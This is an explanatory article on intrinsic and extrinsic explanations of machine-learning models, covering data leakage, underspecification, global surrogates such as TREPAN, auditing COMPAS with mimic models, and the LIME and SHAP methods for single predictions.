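# Intrinsic and extrinsic explanations of machine-learning models, and their use in judging predictors

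## Why a test score does not settle how good a predictor is

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Some models are simple enough that their own structure serves as the description. For the others, researchers build a second model or a separate procedure that describes the first from outside. The field that studies both kinds of explanation is called explainable AI or interpretable machine learning, and one of its aims is to help people decide whether a model is any good. People usually use a test score to decide this, so this section starts with how test scores work and where they go wrong.

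A predictor is a model that maps an input (a patient's record, a photograph, a paragraph) to a label, a number or a piece of text. A training procedure takes examples with known answers and adjusts the predictor until its outputs are close to those answers. A flexible enough predictor could do this by memorising the examples, so developers hold back some of them and test the finished predictor on those. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. Many studies instead report the AUC, which is the probability that the predictor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

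If the held-out examples are a random sample from the same source as the training data, a predictor's accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its accuracy on further examples from that source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a contract about average performance on future data from the training source. The contract does not cover data from other sources. It is also of little use if the training source contains hints that will be missing when the predictor is used.

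### Data leakage

*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that the model should not have. The best-known case comes from the KDD Cup 2008, a competition in which Siemens supplied data for detecting breast cancer from images. The training set covered 1,712 patients, 118 of them with cancer, and described each suspicious spot by 117 numerical features. Perlich, Melville and colleagues, who won the competition, noticed that the patient's ID number predicted the diagnosis (*Breast Cancer Identification*, 2008). Of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 36% had cancer. The rate was 1% for IDs between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% for IDs above 4,000,000. Within that top range, all 18 patients with cancer had IDs below 4,870,000, while more than a thousand patients had IDs above that number.

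An ID number has no biological connection to cancer. The organisers later explained that the pattern arose because they had pooled examples from different time periods to get more positive cases. The pattern also held in the test data, so using the ID improved a predictor's held-out score. One of the two tasks was to list as many surely healthy patients as possible, and a single patient with cancer on the list disqualified the entry. Without the ID, the team's models typically listed a cancer patient within the first 200 names. With it, they listed about 1,100 patients before including one with cancer.

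Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, use the patient ID to argue for explanations. They say the problem would be very hard to find from the raw data and predictions, whereas an explanation would list the ID among the reasons for a prediction. That seems right for the ID itself, although explanations are not the only way to find it, since Perlich and colleagues credit open-minded exploration of the data for their discovery. The argument works less well for what the team found next. They suspected that the leak would remain after the ID was removed, and tested this by trying to predict a patient's ID range from the 117 features alone, using only the harmless spots. A logistic regression identified the lowest range with an AUC of 0.865 and the highest with 0.75. The features carried some trace of where the images came from, perhaps machine calibration, and probably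 every entrant benefited without knowing it. The organisers had not said what the features meant, so an explanation that cited one by its number would not have alarmed anyone.

Two single-author preprints from 2026 tried to measure how much leakage usually matters by running the same analysis with and without a deliberate leak. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) made 600 such comparisons on eight datasets. Using the test labels to choose input features raised AUC by an average of 1.9 points (on a scale of 100), and copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data raised it by 1.5. Rescaling the features with statistics from the whole dataset, which textbooks warn against, made no measurable difference. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) found much the same ordering over 2,047 datasets, and picking the best of several models by its test results added about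 4 points. These are averages over artificial leaks in clean tabular data, and Sharma warns that real leaks can be far larger. Real leaks are also common. Roth cites a running survey in which Kapoor and Narayanan had counted 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

### Distribution shift and shortcuts

Roth also tried datasets in which time matters. Developers usually pick the held-out cases at random, which mixes past and future, while a predictor in use is applied only to future cases. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, the random split overstated AUC by 2.3 points on average. This is a mild case of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers tested a predictor and the data it receives in use. A new hospital, a new camera or a different population can also cause it.

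Much of the harm from distribution shift comes through shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the available data but not where the predictor will be used. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous, and the ink was visible in the photographs. The ink is informative because the doctors may have known things the photographs do not show, so the most accurate predictor on held-out photographs has to use it. But in a clinic, the predictor is supposed to help with the diagnosis before anyone has marked the lesion. Testing on more photographs from the same archive would not reveal this fault. (The ink could also be classed as leakage, since it carries a doctor's verdict into the input, and the border between shift and leakage is not sharp.) Text classifiers can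 use shortcuts too, as did the newsgroup classifier with 94% held-out accuracy that relied on words like "Posting" and "Host".

### Equal scores, different predictors

D'Amour and colleagues observed that predictors from the same training procedure often fail in different ways, which a conflict between the test and the real task cannot fully explain. They attribute these differences to underspecification. A training pipeline (the data, the family of models and the training procedure) is underspecified when it can return many predictors with about the same held-out performance. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently on other data.

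A related notion is the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Take a family of models F and a loss L, which is the average penalty for errors. Write L* for the lowest loss that any model in the family achieves, and choose a small margin ε. The Rashomon set is then

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }.

If the best loss is 0.100 and the margin is 0.005, every model with a loss up to 0.105 belongs to the Rashomon set. A large set is dangerous only when its members disagree on inputs they will be used on and the training procedure provides no basis for choosing among them.

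D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with the standard textbook model of an epidemic, which has two parameters. The transmission rate β is the number of people an infected person infects per day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic each infected person adds β new infections a day, while a fraction 1/D of the infected recover, so the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore fix the difference and leave β and D themselves open. Suppose the counts grow by 0.2 a day, which means they double about every three and a half days. All of these fit:

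| β (per day) | D (days) | β − 1/D | Share of the population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5% |

The last column is calculated from the model's equations. Infections peak when the susceptible share of the population has fallen to 1/(βD), and at that moment the infected share is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). The three versions score equally well on a test set made up of every fifth day of the early counts, but their forecasts of the peak for a city of a million people range from 15,000 infected to 300,000. In the simulations of D'Amour and colleagues, the forecast depended on the value of D that the fitting procedure happened to start from.

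An epidemiologist can break the tie by reading D. If patients with this disease stay infectious for about ten days, the versions with D = 2 and D = 1 are wrong, whatever their score. This is the basic case for using explanations to judge predictors. The method requires a description of the predictor that a person can read, and knowledge from outside the data to check it against.

The same thing happens with real data when predictors use different features. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of pressure inside the eye from genetic variants in the UK Biobank. Many variants tend to occur together, so one can stand in for another, and each predictor used a different selection of stand-ins. All of them performed about equally well on held-out British patients, but their performance varied far more on patients whom the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between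 the two sets of results was only 0.135, so the British scores were little help in choosing a predictor for the other patients.

The 2022 study *Predicting is not Understanding* trains sets of models to agree on the usual test and differ elsewhere. It argues that, without further assumptions, validation on data from the training source is not a reliable way to choose a model for use outside it. The paper acknowledges that other researchers have suggested the opposite, and adds that a good result on shifted data may also be luck. It is harder to say how often the problem matters in practice. D'Amour and colleagues found signs of it in every application they tried, from image classification to health records, but they describe some of the evidence as subtle.

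As a remedy, they propose stress tests, which check a predictor on particular subgroups, on deliberately altered data, or on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. These tests are worth running with or without explanations, but someone must first suspect the right problem, and an explanation can sometimes point to it.

### Where an explanation comes from

An intrinsic explanation is one that a person reads from the predictor's own structure, which its designers built to be readable. The usual examples are short decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and linear models with few features, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. When the Rashomon set (the models that score about as well as the best one) is large, it may include a predictor this simple, and developers who choose it give up little accuracy.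 An extrinsic explanation comes from an explainer, a model or procedure separate from the predictor.

Most of the literature uses "post-hoc" for extrinsic explanations. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) also lists "explanation by design" for intrinsic explanations and "black-box explanation" for extrinsic ones, a black box being a model whose workings people cannot follow. *Explainable Deep Learning* (Ras, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses "intrinsic" more loosely, for any neural network designed to output an explanation along with its answer.

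"Post-hoc" is a poor opposite for "intrinsic" because it refers to when an explanation is obtained, after training, while "intrinsic" refers to where the explanation is found. For example, the weights of a linear model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital are an intrinsic explanation, but people read them after training too. Permutation importance for the same model measures how far accuracy drops when only one feature's values are shuffled among the held-out patients. This procedure doesn't use the weights and works the same way on a neural network, so its result is an extrinsic explanation, even though the linear model is itself readable. *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, part of a textbook on the subject, makes the same point with a decision tree.

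The two explanations can also differ. Suppose the model puts a large weight on a disease that one patient in a thousand has. Shuffling that column barely changes the model's accuracy, so the column's importance is near zero. Both numbers are correct. The weight measures how much having the disease changes a patient's prediction, while the importance measures how much accuracy over all patients depends on knowing who has it.

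An explanation can also be learned alongside the answer without coming from the computation that produced it. The networks that Ras and colleagues describe learn to answer and to explain in a single training run, so their explanations are not post-hoc, but this does not show that the explanations describe how the networks computed their answers.

The words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" also describe ways of evaluating an explanation. An intrinsic evaluation examines the explanation on its own, for instance by checking it against the predictor. An extrinsic evaluation measures whether the explanation helps somebody do a task. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) had experts and novices play a trivia game with a computer teammate and measured how much different explanations improved their play. The explanations came from the workings of the computer's own linear model, so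 this was an extrinsic evaluation of intrinsic explanations.

### Global and local, fidelity and faithfulness

A global explanation describes the predictor's behaviour over all inputs, and a local one describes a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a lot in one and hardly at all in the other. For example, a predictor might rely on age for nearly every patient but ignore it for the few with a positive biopsy.

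Many extrinsic explanations are surrogates, simpler models fitted to the predictor's outputs. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the predictor's on given inputs. If the two give the same label for 950 of 1,000 inputs, fidelity is 95%. Fidelity does not measure whether the labels are correct, so a surrogate can have perfect fidelity to a predictor that is usually wrong.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) defines faithfulness as the accuracy with which an explanation reflects the model's internal state, which is a stricter requirement than fidelity. With the breast cancer data, for example, a hypothetical predictor might never receive the patient ID but infer the source of an image from traces of the machine's calibration. A surrogate given the ID as an input might copy every one of the predictor's outputs by looking up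 the ID range. Its fidelity would be 100%, but it would name a feature that the predictor never had. This is another case of underspecification, this time in the explainer, because many surrogates fit the same outputs equally well and the fit does not show which of them gives the right reasons.

Authors do not use "faithfulness" and "fidelity" consistently. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it matches the predictor's behaviour near one input, which is fidelity. Pinto and Paquette note that other writers say "high-fidelity" when they mean faithful. Bodria and colleagues use "faithfulness" for one measurement, the correlation between the importance an explainer assigns to features and the drop in performance when they are removed.

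Neither property is the same as plausibility, which Pinto and Paquette define as agreement with human intuition. They treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model. For example, a faithful explanation might show that a diagnosis rests on a patient's ID number. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous because people then credit the predictor with reasons it never used.

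## Fitting a simpler model to imitate the whole predictor

A global surrogate is a simpler model, often a short decision tree, that imitates a predictor over all its inputs so that people can study the surrogate instead of the predictor. Ras and colleagues call this model distillation, but that name also covers compressing several networks into one, which may be no easier to read.

### Building a surrogate and measuring its fidelity

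The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs. They can be the predictor's training data, other records from the same source, or artificial inputs.
2. Run the predictor on each input and record its output. The true labels play no part.
3. Fit a readable model to these pairs of inputs and outputs.
4. Run both models on new inputs and measure how closely their outputs match.

Write f for the predictor, g for the surrogate and x₁, …, xₙ for the new inputs. For labels, fidelity is the rate of agreement:

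agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the labels match and 0 when they differ. For numerical outputs the usual measure is R² against the predictor, where f̄ is the predictor's average output:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives the average output scores 0. A larger tree usually copies the predictor better but is harder to read, so the person fitting it has to balance the two. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes this trade-off as a single objective, a measure of fit plus a weight λ times a measure of simplicity, and warns that a global surrogate may smooth away regions where the predictor behaves differently.

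A single fidelity figure leaves a lot open. Suppose a predictor is right on 900 of 1,000 cases with yes-or-no answers, and its surrogate agrees with it on 900. Whenever the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The surrogate's own accuracy therefore depends on where the 100 disagreements fall:

| Disagreements where the predictor was right | Disagreements where the predictor was wrong | Surrogate's accuracy |
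|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80% |
| 90 | 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 50 | 90% |
| 0 | 100 | 100% |

The second row shows the expected result if the disagreements are unrelated to the predictor's errors. The disagreements may also all fall in one subgroup. If 100 of the cases are patients over 80, the surrogate could give the opposite answer to the predictor's for all of them, match it on every other case, and still have 90% fidelity. Anyone who publishes a surrogate should therefore report fidelity by subgroup, which requires no further model runs once the outputs are recorded.

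*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025), a small study of linear surrogates, shows the gap between fidelity and accuracy on real data. A neural network that predicted medical insurance costs had an R² of 0.87 against the true costs. A linear surrogate copied the network with an R² of 0.92, but scored only 0.67 against the true costs. A linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78. With unlimited data and a network that had learned the correct average cost for every input, the two linear models would have been identical, because least squares gives the same linear model whether it is fitted to outcomes or to their averages. The surrogate's lower score must therefore come from the network's errors or the limited sample.

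Fidelity is also of little use for predicting what happens under distribution shift. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of areas by income. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 both in that range and in the richest tenth, where the network had no training data. Yet the surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle range and better in the richest tenth.

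### Growing a tree by querying the predictor

An ordinary decision-tree algorithm divides the training examples into smaller and smaller groups, so it has few examples left when it chooses the lower splits. A surrogate can avoid this shortage because the predictor can label any number of new inputs. TREPAN, a 1996 algorithm that Craven and Shavlik describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, uses this idea.

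TREPAN starts with a single node and uses the network to label the training examples. Before splitting a node, it needs a minimum number of examples there (1,000 in the experiments). If too few training examples reach the node, TREPAN makes new ones that satisfy all the conditions on the path from the root, drawing each feature at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, and labels them with the network. A split can be a test on one feature or an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".

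The algorithm grows the tree where it expects the largest gain in fidelity. It gives each node n the priority

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that 30% of inputs reach, with 80% fidelity, has priority 0.06. It comes before a node that 5% of inputs reach with 50% fidelity, whose priority is 0.025. TREPAN stops splitting a node when it is confident that nearly all inputs there get the same label from the network, and it stops altogether at a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes.

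They compared the extracted trees with trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned from the true labels:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

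The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller. On protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 internal nodes and C4.5's had 155, although m-of-n tests can combine several conditions in one node. The promoter tree was right more often than it agreed with its network. Using the same arithmetic as for the 1,000 cases above, the two disagreed on 14.3% of sequences, and the tree was right and the network wrong on about two fifths of those. Someone studying the tree to find the network's mistakes would have missed these.

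TREPAN draws each feature independently, which produces combinations that never occur, such as a newborn with thirty years of work experience. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) instead fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training inputs, which preserves some of the correlations between features. At each node, the method samples from the part of this mixture that satisfies the conditions on the path to that node. An older method, born-again trees, samples from the whole distribution and discards samples that don't reach the node, so it runs short of examples deep in the tree.

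In one comparison, the new trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, another standard algorithm, on all twelve predictors, though often by a small margin. They were also more stable. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same diabetes predictor with 20,000 samples per split, two trees shared on average 67% of their nodes, against 25% for born-again trees. About a third of the tree could therefore still change from one run to the next. Bastani and colleagues prove that with enough samples the tree converges to the one their procedure would build from unlimited samples. This guarantees stability, but the resulting tree may still be a poor copy of the predictor.

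The diabetes tree did reveal a fault. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it predicted a low risk for anyone with one of several unrelated diagnoses, including a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to avoid diabetes, while patients without such a diagnosis may not have known they were at risk. If so, using the predictor to assign preventive care would take care away from people who were benefiting from it. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the predictor itself (a random forest, which combines many trees) had the same pattern. A ranking of features by their influence over all patients would not have shown it, since none of these diagnoses was in the top 40. However, the forest was a weak predictor, with an F1 score of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false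 alarms.

### Auditing a risk score with two models

Both extraction methods need to run the predictor on new inputs, which the owner of a commercial predictor may not allow. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, assume that an auditor has only a table of past cases with their risk scores and true outcomes. The auditor trains two readable models on the same cases and features, a mimic model to predict the risk score and an outcome model to predict the true outcome. If a feature has different effects in the two models, the predictor may be using it in a way the outcomes do not support.

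Both models have to be directly comparable. Tan and colleagues use additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature (plus terms for some pairs of features), so an auditor can subtract one model's age curve from the other's. They compute confidence intervals for the differences. If the relation between a score and the frequency of outcomes isn't linear, they first rescale the score to make it linear, since the nonlinearity would otherwise show up as a difference between the models.

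The method was tested on two scores whose inputs were known. The first was a published formula for the risk that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon, applied to 126,457 records with 40 features. The formula gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero. The second was a Chicago police score for involvement in shootings. The police had released 16 features and said that the score used 8 of them. The mimic model found effects for those 8 and none for the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model found effects for the unused features, so the mimic model was not simply reproducing patterns in the outcomes.

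Tan and colleagues then audited COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The data came from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request by the news organisation ProPublica, and covered fewer than 7,000 people. The two models agreed on the effect of prior offences. They disagreed on several other features:

- **Age.** The mimic model gave low risk to people aged 18 and 19, while the outcome model put the highest risk at the youngest ages. The models also differed above age 70.
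- **Race.** The mimic model gave African Americans a higher risk, and white people a lower one, than the outcomes supported.
- **Gender.** The mimic model gave women a higher risk than the outcomes supported, and men a lower one.

Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination, and that some groups were small. Only 3% of the people were between 18 and 20, and 0.5% were over 70.

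The larger problem is that the mimic model was a poor copy, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale of 1 to 10. If all ten scores were equally common, always guessing the midpoint would give an error of 2.9, so an error of 2 corresponds to an R² of about 0.5. A random forest did no better, and adding 3,000 people to the training data barely helped. Tan and colleagues suspected that COMPAS used features missing from the data and devised a test for this. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the mimic model and the outcome model should make their larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores in the study. The differences in the list above may therefore be partly due to features missing from the auditors' data.

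### Rudin's objection and the COMPAS dispute

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such methods should not be used in decisions about bail or medical treatment. She says a surrogate cannot match the predictor everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the predictor. If it agrees 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and someone who doesn't know which ones cannot trust any given explanation.

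This argument is weaker when the predictor's output for the case is available, as a COMPAS score is to a judge. Anyone who has that output can compare it with the surrogate's and discard the surrogate's explanation if the two differ. The problem remains for hypothetical cases, such as the same defendant with one fewer arrest, if nobody can run the predictor on them.

Her second argument is that a surrogate may rely on features the predictor does not use even when their outputs match, as the hypothetical surrogate that looked up patient IDs did. In 2016 ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear in these features and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If the true effect of age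 is a curve and the surrogate can only fit a straight line, the race coefficient can account for some of the difference. She proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

The additive model of Tan and colleagues can fit curves, so the objection about linearity does not apply to it, but the objection about missing features does. If COMPAS uses a feature that is correlated with race and absent from the Broward data, the mimic model could attribute that feature's effect to race. It would still be true that people of different races with similar recorded features tend to get different scores, but it would not follow that COMPAS takes race into account. The difference in scores may matter more to someone worried about unequal treatment, and Tan and colleagues deliberately include protected features in the mimic model to detect it, even if the score excludes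 those features.

Queries could settle whether a predictor uses race. An auditor would change the race on a record, leave everything else alone, and see whether the score changed. TREPAN's independent sampling similarly breaks the correlation between race and age. This is an advantage of the odd artificial inputs, although some of the surrogate's limited size also goes to fitting people who don't exist. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter surrogate, which must equal the predictor on every input in the domain of interest. If that domain includes every combination of feature values, such a surrogate cannot depend on race unless the predictor does. As Rudin says, it could then replace the predictor.

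Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start instead of COMPAS. The CORELS algorithm produced one with three rules for the Broward data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this model is about as accurate as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs.

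### Rationalisation or idealisation

A more general objection is that surrogates only rationalise, giving reasons that sound right but have no connection to how the predictor produced its output. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the argument as follows. A surrogate computes a different function from the predictor and sometimes gives different outputs. A model with both defects probably gives no significant understanding of the predictor, and therefore surrogates give none.

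Fleisher accepts that surrogates have these defects but denies that the defects rule out understanding, because many scientific models share them. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by assuming that its molecules do not interact. Real molecules do interact, and the law's predictions are slightly off even under good conditions, but students still learn something true about gases from it. Fleisher says a deliberate falsehood can help in three ways: by making a model simple enough to grasp, by setting factors to zero to mark that they make no important difference, and by removing some real influences so that others are easier to see. He works through the example of LIME, a method that fits a surrogate near one input, but his argument also applies to global surrogates.

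The reply refutes the claim that surrogates can never explain, but it is less help in judging a particular surrogate. Physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, whereas the user of a surrogate has to find out when it does. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. Fleisher's own account also excludes some surrogates, such as one that uses race when the predictor ignores it. An idealisation may leave out a factor that makes little difference, but this surrogate adds a factor that makes no difference. Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, and that successful uses may be rare at present.

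### Training the readable model directly

A surrogate gains nothing from its access to the predictor if a readable model trained on the true labels agrees with the predictor just as often. *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations* (Mahya and Fürnkranz, 2023) tests this with random forests. The surrogate method is GLocalX, which merges rules that explain single predictions into one rule set for the whole forest. The alternative is JRip, which learns a rule set from the true labels without using the forest.

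| Dataset | GLocalX fidelity | JRip fidelity | GLocalX accuracy | JRip accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (high or low income) | 94.2% | 95.7% | 76.2% | 83.9% |
| German (credit risk) | 76.4% | 80.9% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| NHANES I (mortality) | 81.9% | 83.8% | 78.8% | 82.3% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 80.4% | 83.6% | 75.6% | 78.2% |

JRip matched the forest more closely than GLocalX did on all four datasets. The comparison somewhat favours JRip, because JRip trained on 80% of the data, including the part used to train the forest, while GLocalX had 20%. JRip also used more rules on the Adult data, 28 compared with 10 for GLocalX. In a second comparison, an additive model mostly did better than a method built from local linear models. Mahya and Fürnkranz say the additive model did better on every dataset, but their figures show one exception in accuracy (credit card fraud) and one in fidelity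 (bank marketing).

Even with these reservations, the result changes how to read a fidelity score. Two models that learn the same task well will agree on most cases whether or not one imitates the other. On the Adult data, a model with no knowledge of the forest reached a fidelity of 96%, so a surrogate's 94% is weak evidence about the forest. The two rule sets also gave different reasons. The JRip rules that Mahya and Fürnkranz print all have being married as their first condition, while the GLocalX rules they print use age, working hours and capital gains. A surrogate's fidelity is informative only to the extent that it exceeds such a baseline, which few of the studies above report.

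Other experiments found that access to the predictor improves accuracy. TREPAN's trees beat trees trained on the true labels. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) found the same for images of handwritten digits and positions in the game Connect-4, at every tree depth tested, up to 10. Its trees learned from the network's numerical scores for each class, which carry more information than a bare label because they show which cases were close. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Rectified Decision Trees*, report that training on a predictor's probabilities also made trees smaller. Eshbaugh's linear models, however, did better with direct training, by 0.78 to 0.67. This may be because trees run out of examples as they grow, whereas a linear model with a few weights does not and so has little to gain from extra labels. No study here tests this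 directly.

What these results mean depends on why someone wants the readable model. If they want it to make predictions, they can use a tree trained on a network's outputs in place of the network. The tree's structure is then an intrinsic explanation, and its fidelity to the network no longer matters. But a defendant with a high COMPAS score needs to know about COMPAS itself, and a better model trained on the same records would only show that the court could have used a different model.

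## Explaining one prediction at a time with a local model

A defendant with a high COMPAS score wants to know what raised that score. A local explanation covers only a single prediction like this one, which is easier than copying the whole predictor. Even a complicated predictor may be close to linear near one input, just as a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight. The two best-known local methods, LIME and SHAP, explain a prediction by giving each feature a number, called its attribution.

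### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the predictor's outputs, so it works the same way on a random forest and on a neural network. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that cited it by January 2025. The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed has five steps:

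1. Divide the input x into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or the patches of similar pixels in a photograph (superpixels). A vector x′ has one entry per part, 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. For the original input, every entry is 1.
2. Make perturbed copies by switching off a random selection of parts. Each copy has its own vector z′ of ones and zeros. Turn it back into an ordinary input z by deleting the missing words or greying out the missing superpixels.
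3. Run the predictor f on each copy and record its output, usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs, using the weights and at most K parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The weights in step 4 come from the kernel

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weights fall. Suppose D² is the number of missing parts and σ is 2. A copy with one part missing then has a weight of 0.78, and a copy with eight missing has a weight of 0.14. The fit in step 5 minimises a weighted squared loss plus a penalty for complexity:

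L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g uses K parts or fewer and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of the selected parts by least squares.

LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on words like "Posting", which appears in 22% of the training documents; 99% of those documents belong to the atheism class. In another example, Google's Inception network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the network was not behaving unreasonably, even though its answer was wrong.

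For tables of numbers, LIME changes values instead of deleting them. By default, it draws new values from a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread as the training data, sorts each numerical feature into four bins, and fits the linear model to which bin each value falls in.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the form

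g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. They proposed three conditions for these numbers. When every feature is present, g must equal the predictor's output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the input must have an attribution of zero (missingness). And if the predictor changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution must not fall (consistency).

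Only one set of numbers meets all three conditions. These are the Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Write N for the set of n features and v(S) for the predictor's output given only the features in S. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. To see what the formula does, imagine revealing the features one at a time. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i comes right after the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly those features come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that feature i makes, over all orders. In any single order, the changes lead step by step from the output with no features to the actual prediction, so the attributions always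 add up:

φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − baseline

*The Explanation Game* (2019) gives two common baselines: the predictor's average output and its output for a reference input, such as an empty text.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is the application of Shapley values to predictions, with v(S) defined as the expected output given the values of the features in S. An exact calculation needs every subset of the features, which is 256 subsets for 8 features and over a billion for 30. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed KernelSHAP, which samples subsets and gets the Shapley values from a weighted linear fit. The method is LIME with no complexity penalty and a different kernel:

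π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of features present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n features. With four features, a copy with one or three present has a weight of 0.25, and a copy with two present has a weight of 0.125. LIME's weights fall steadily as features go missing, but these weights rise again when almost no features are left. The weight is infinite at k = 0 and k = n. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) writes these infinite weights as two constraints, that the fit must exactly equal the baseline when no features are present and the prediction when all are.

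### One prediction explained by both methods

Suppose a predictor gives the probability that a borrower will default. Feature a is 1 if the borrower has missed a payment, feature b is 1 if the borrower has recently changed jobs, and

f = 0.2 + 0.6a + 0.1b + 0.1ab

The borrower in question has done both, so f = 1.0. A linear fit that weights all four possible inputs equally gives 0.175 + 0.65a + 0.15b:

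| a | b | Predictor's output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.825 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.975 |

With equal weights, each slope is a difference between two averages. The outputs with a = 1 average 0.9 and those with a = 0 average 0.25, so the slope for a is 0.65. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, with a wide kernel, a superpixel in a photograph similarly has a large coefficient if the output is much higher when that superpixel is present.

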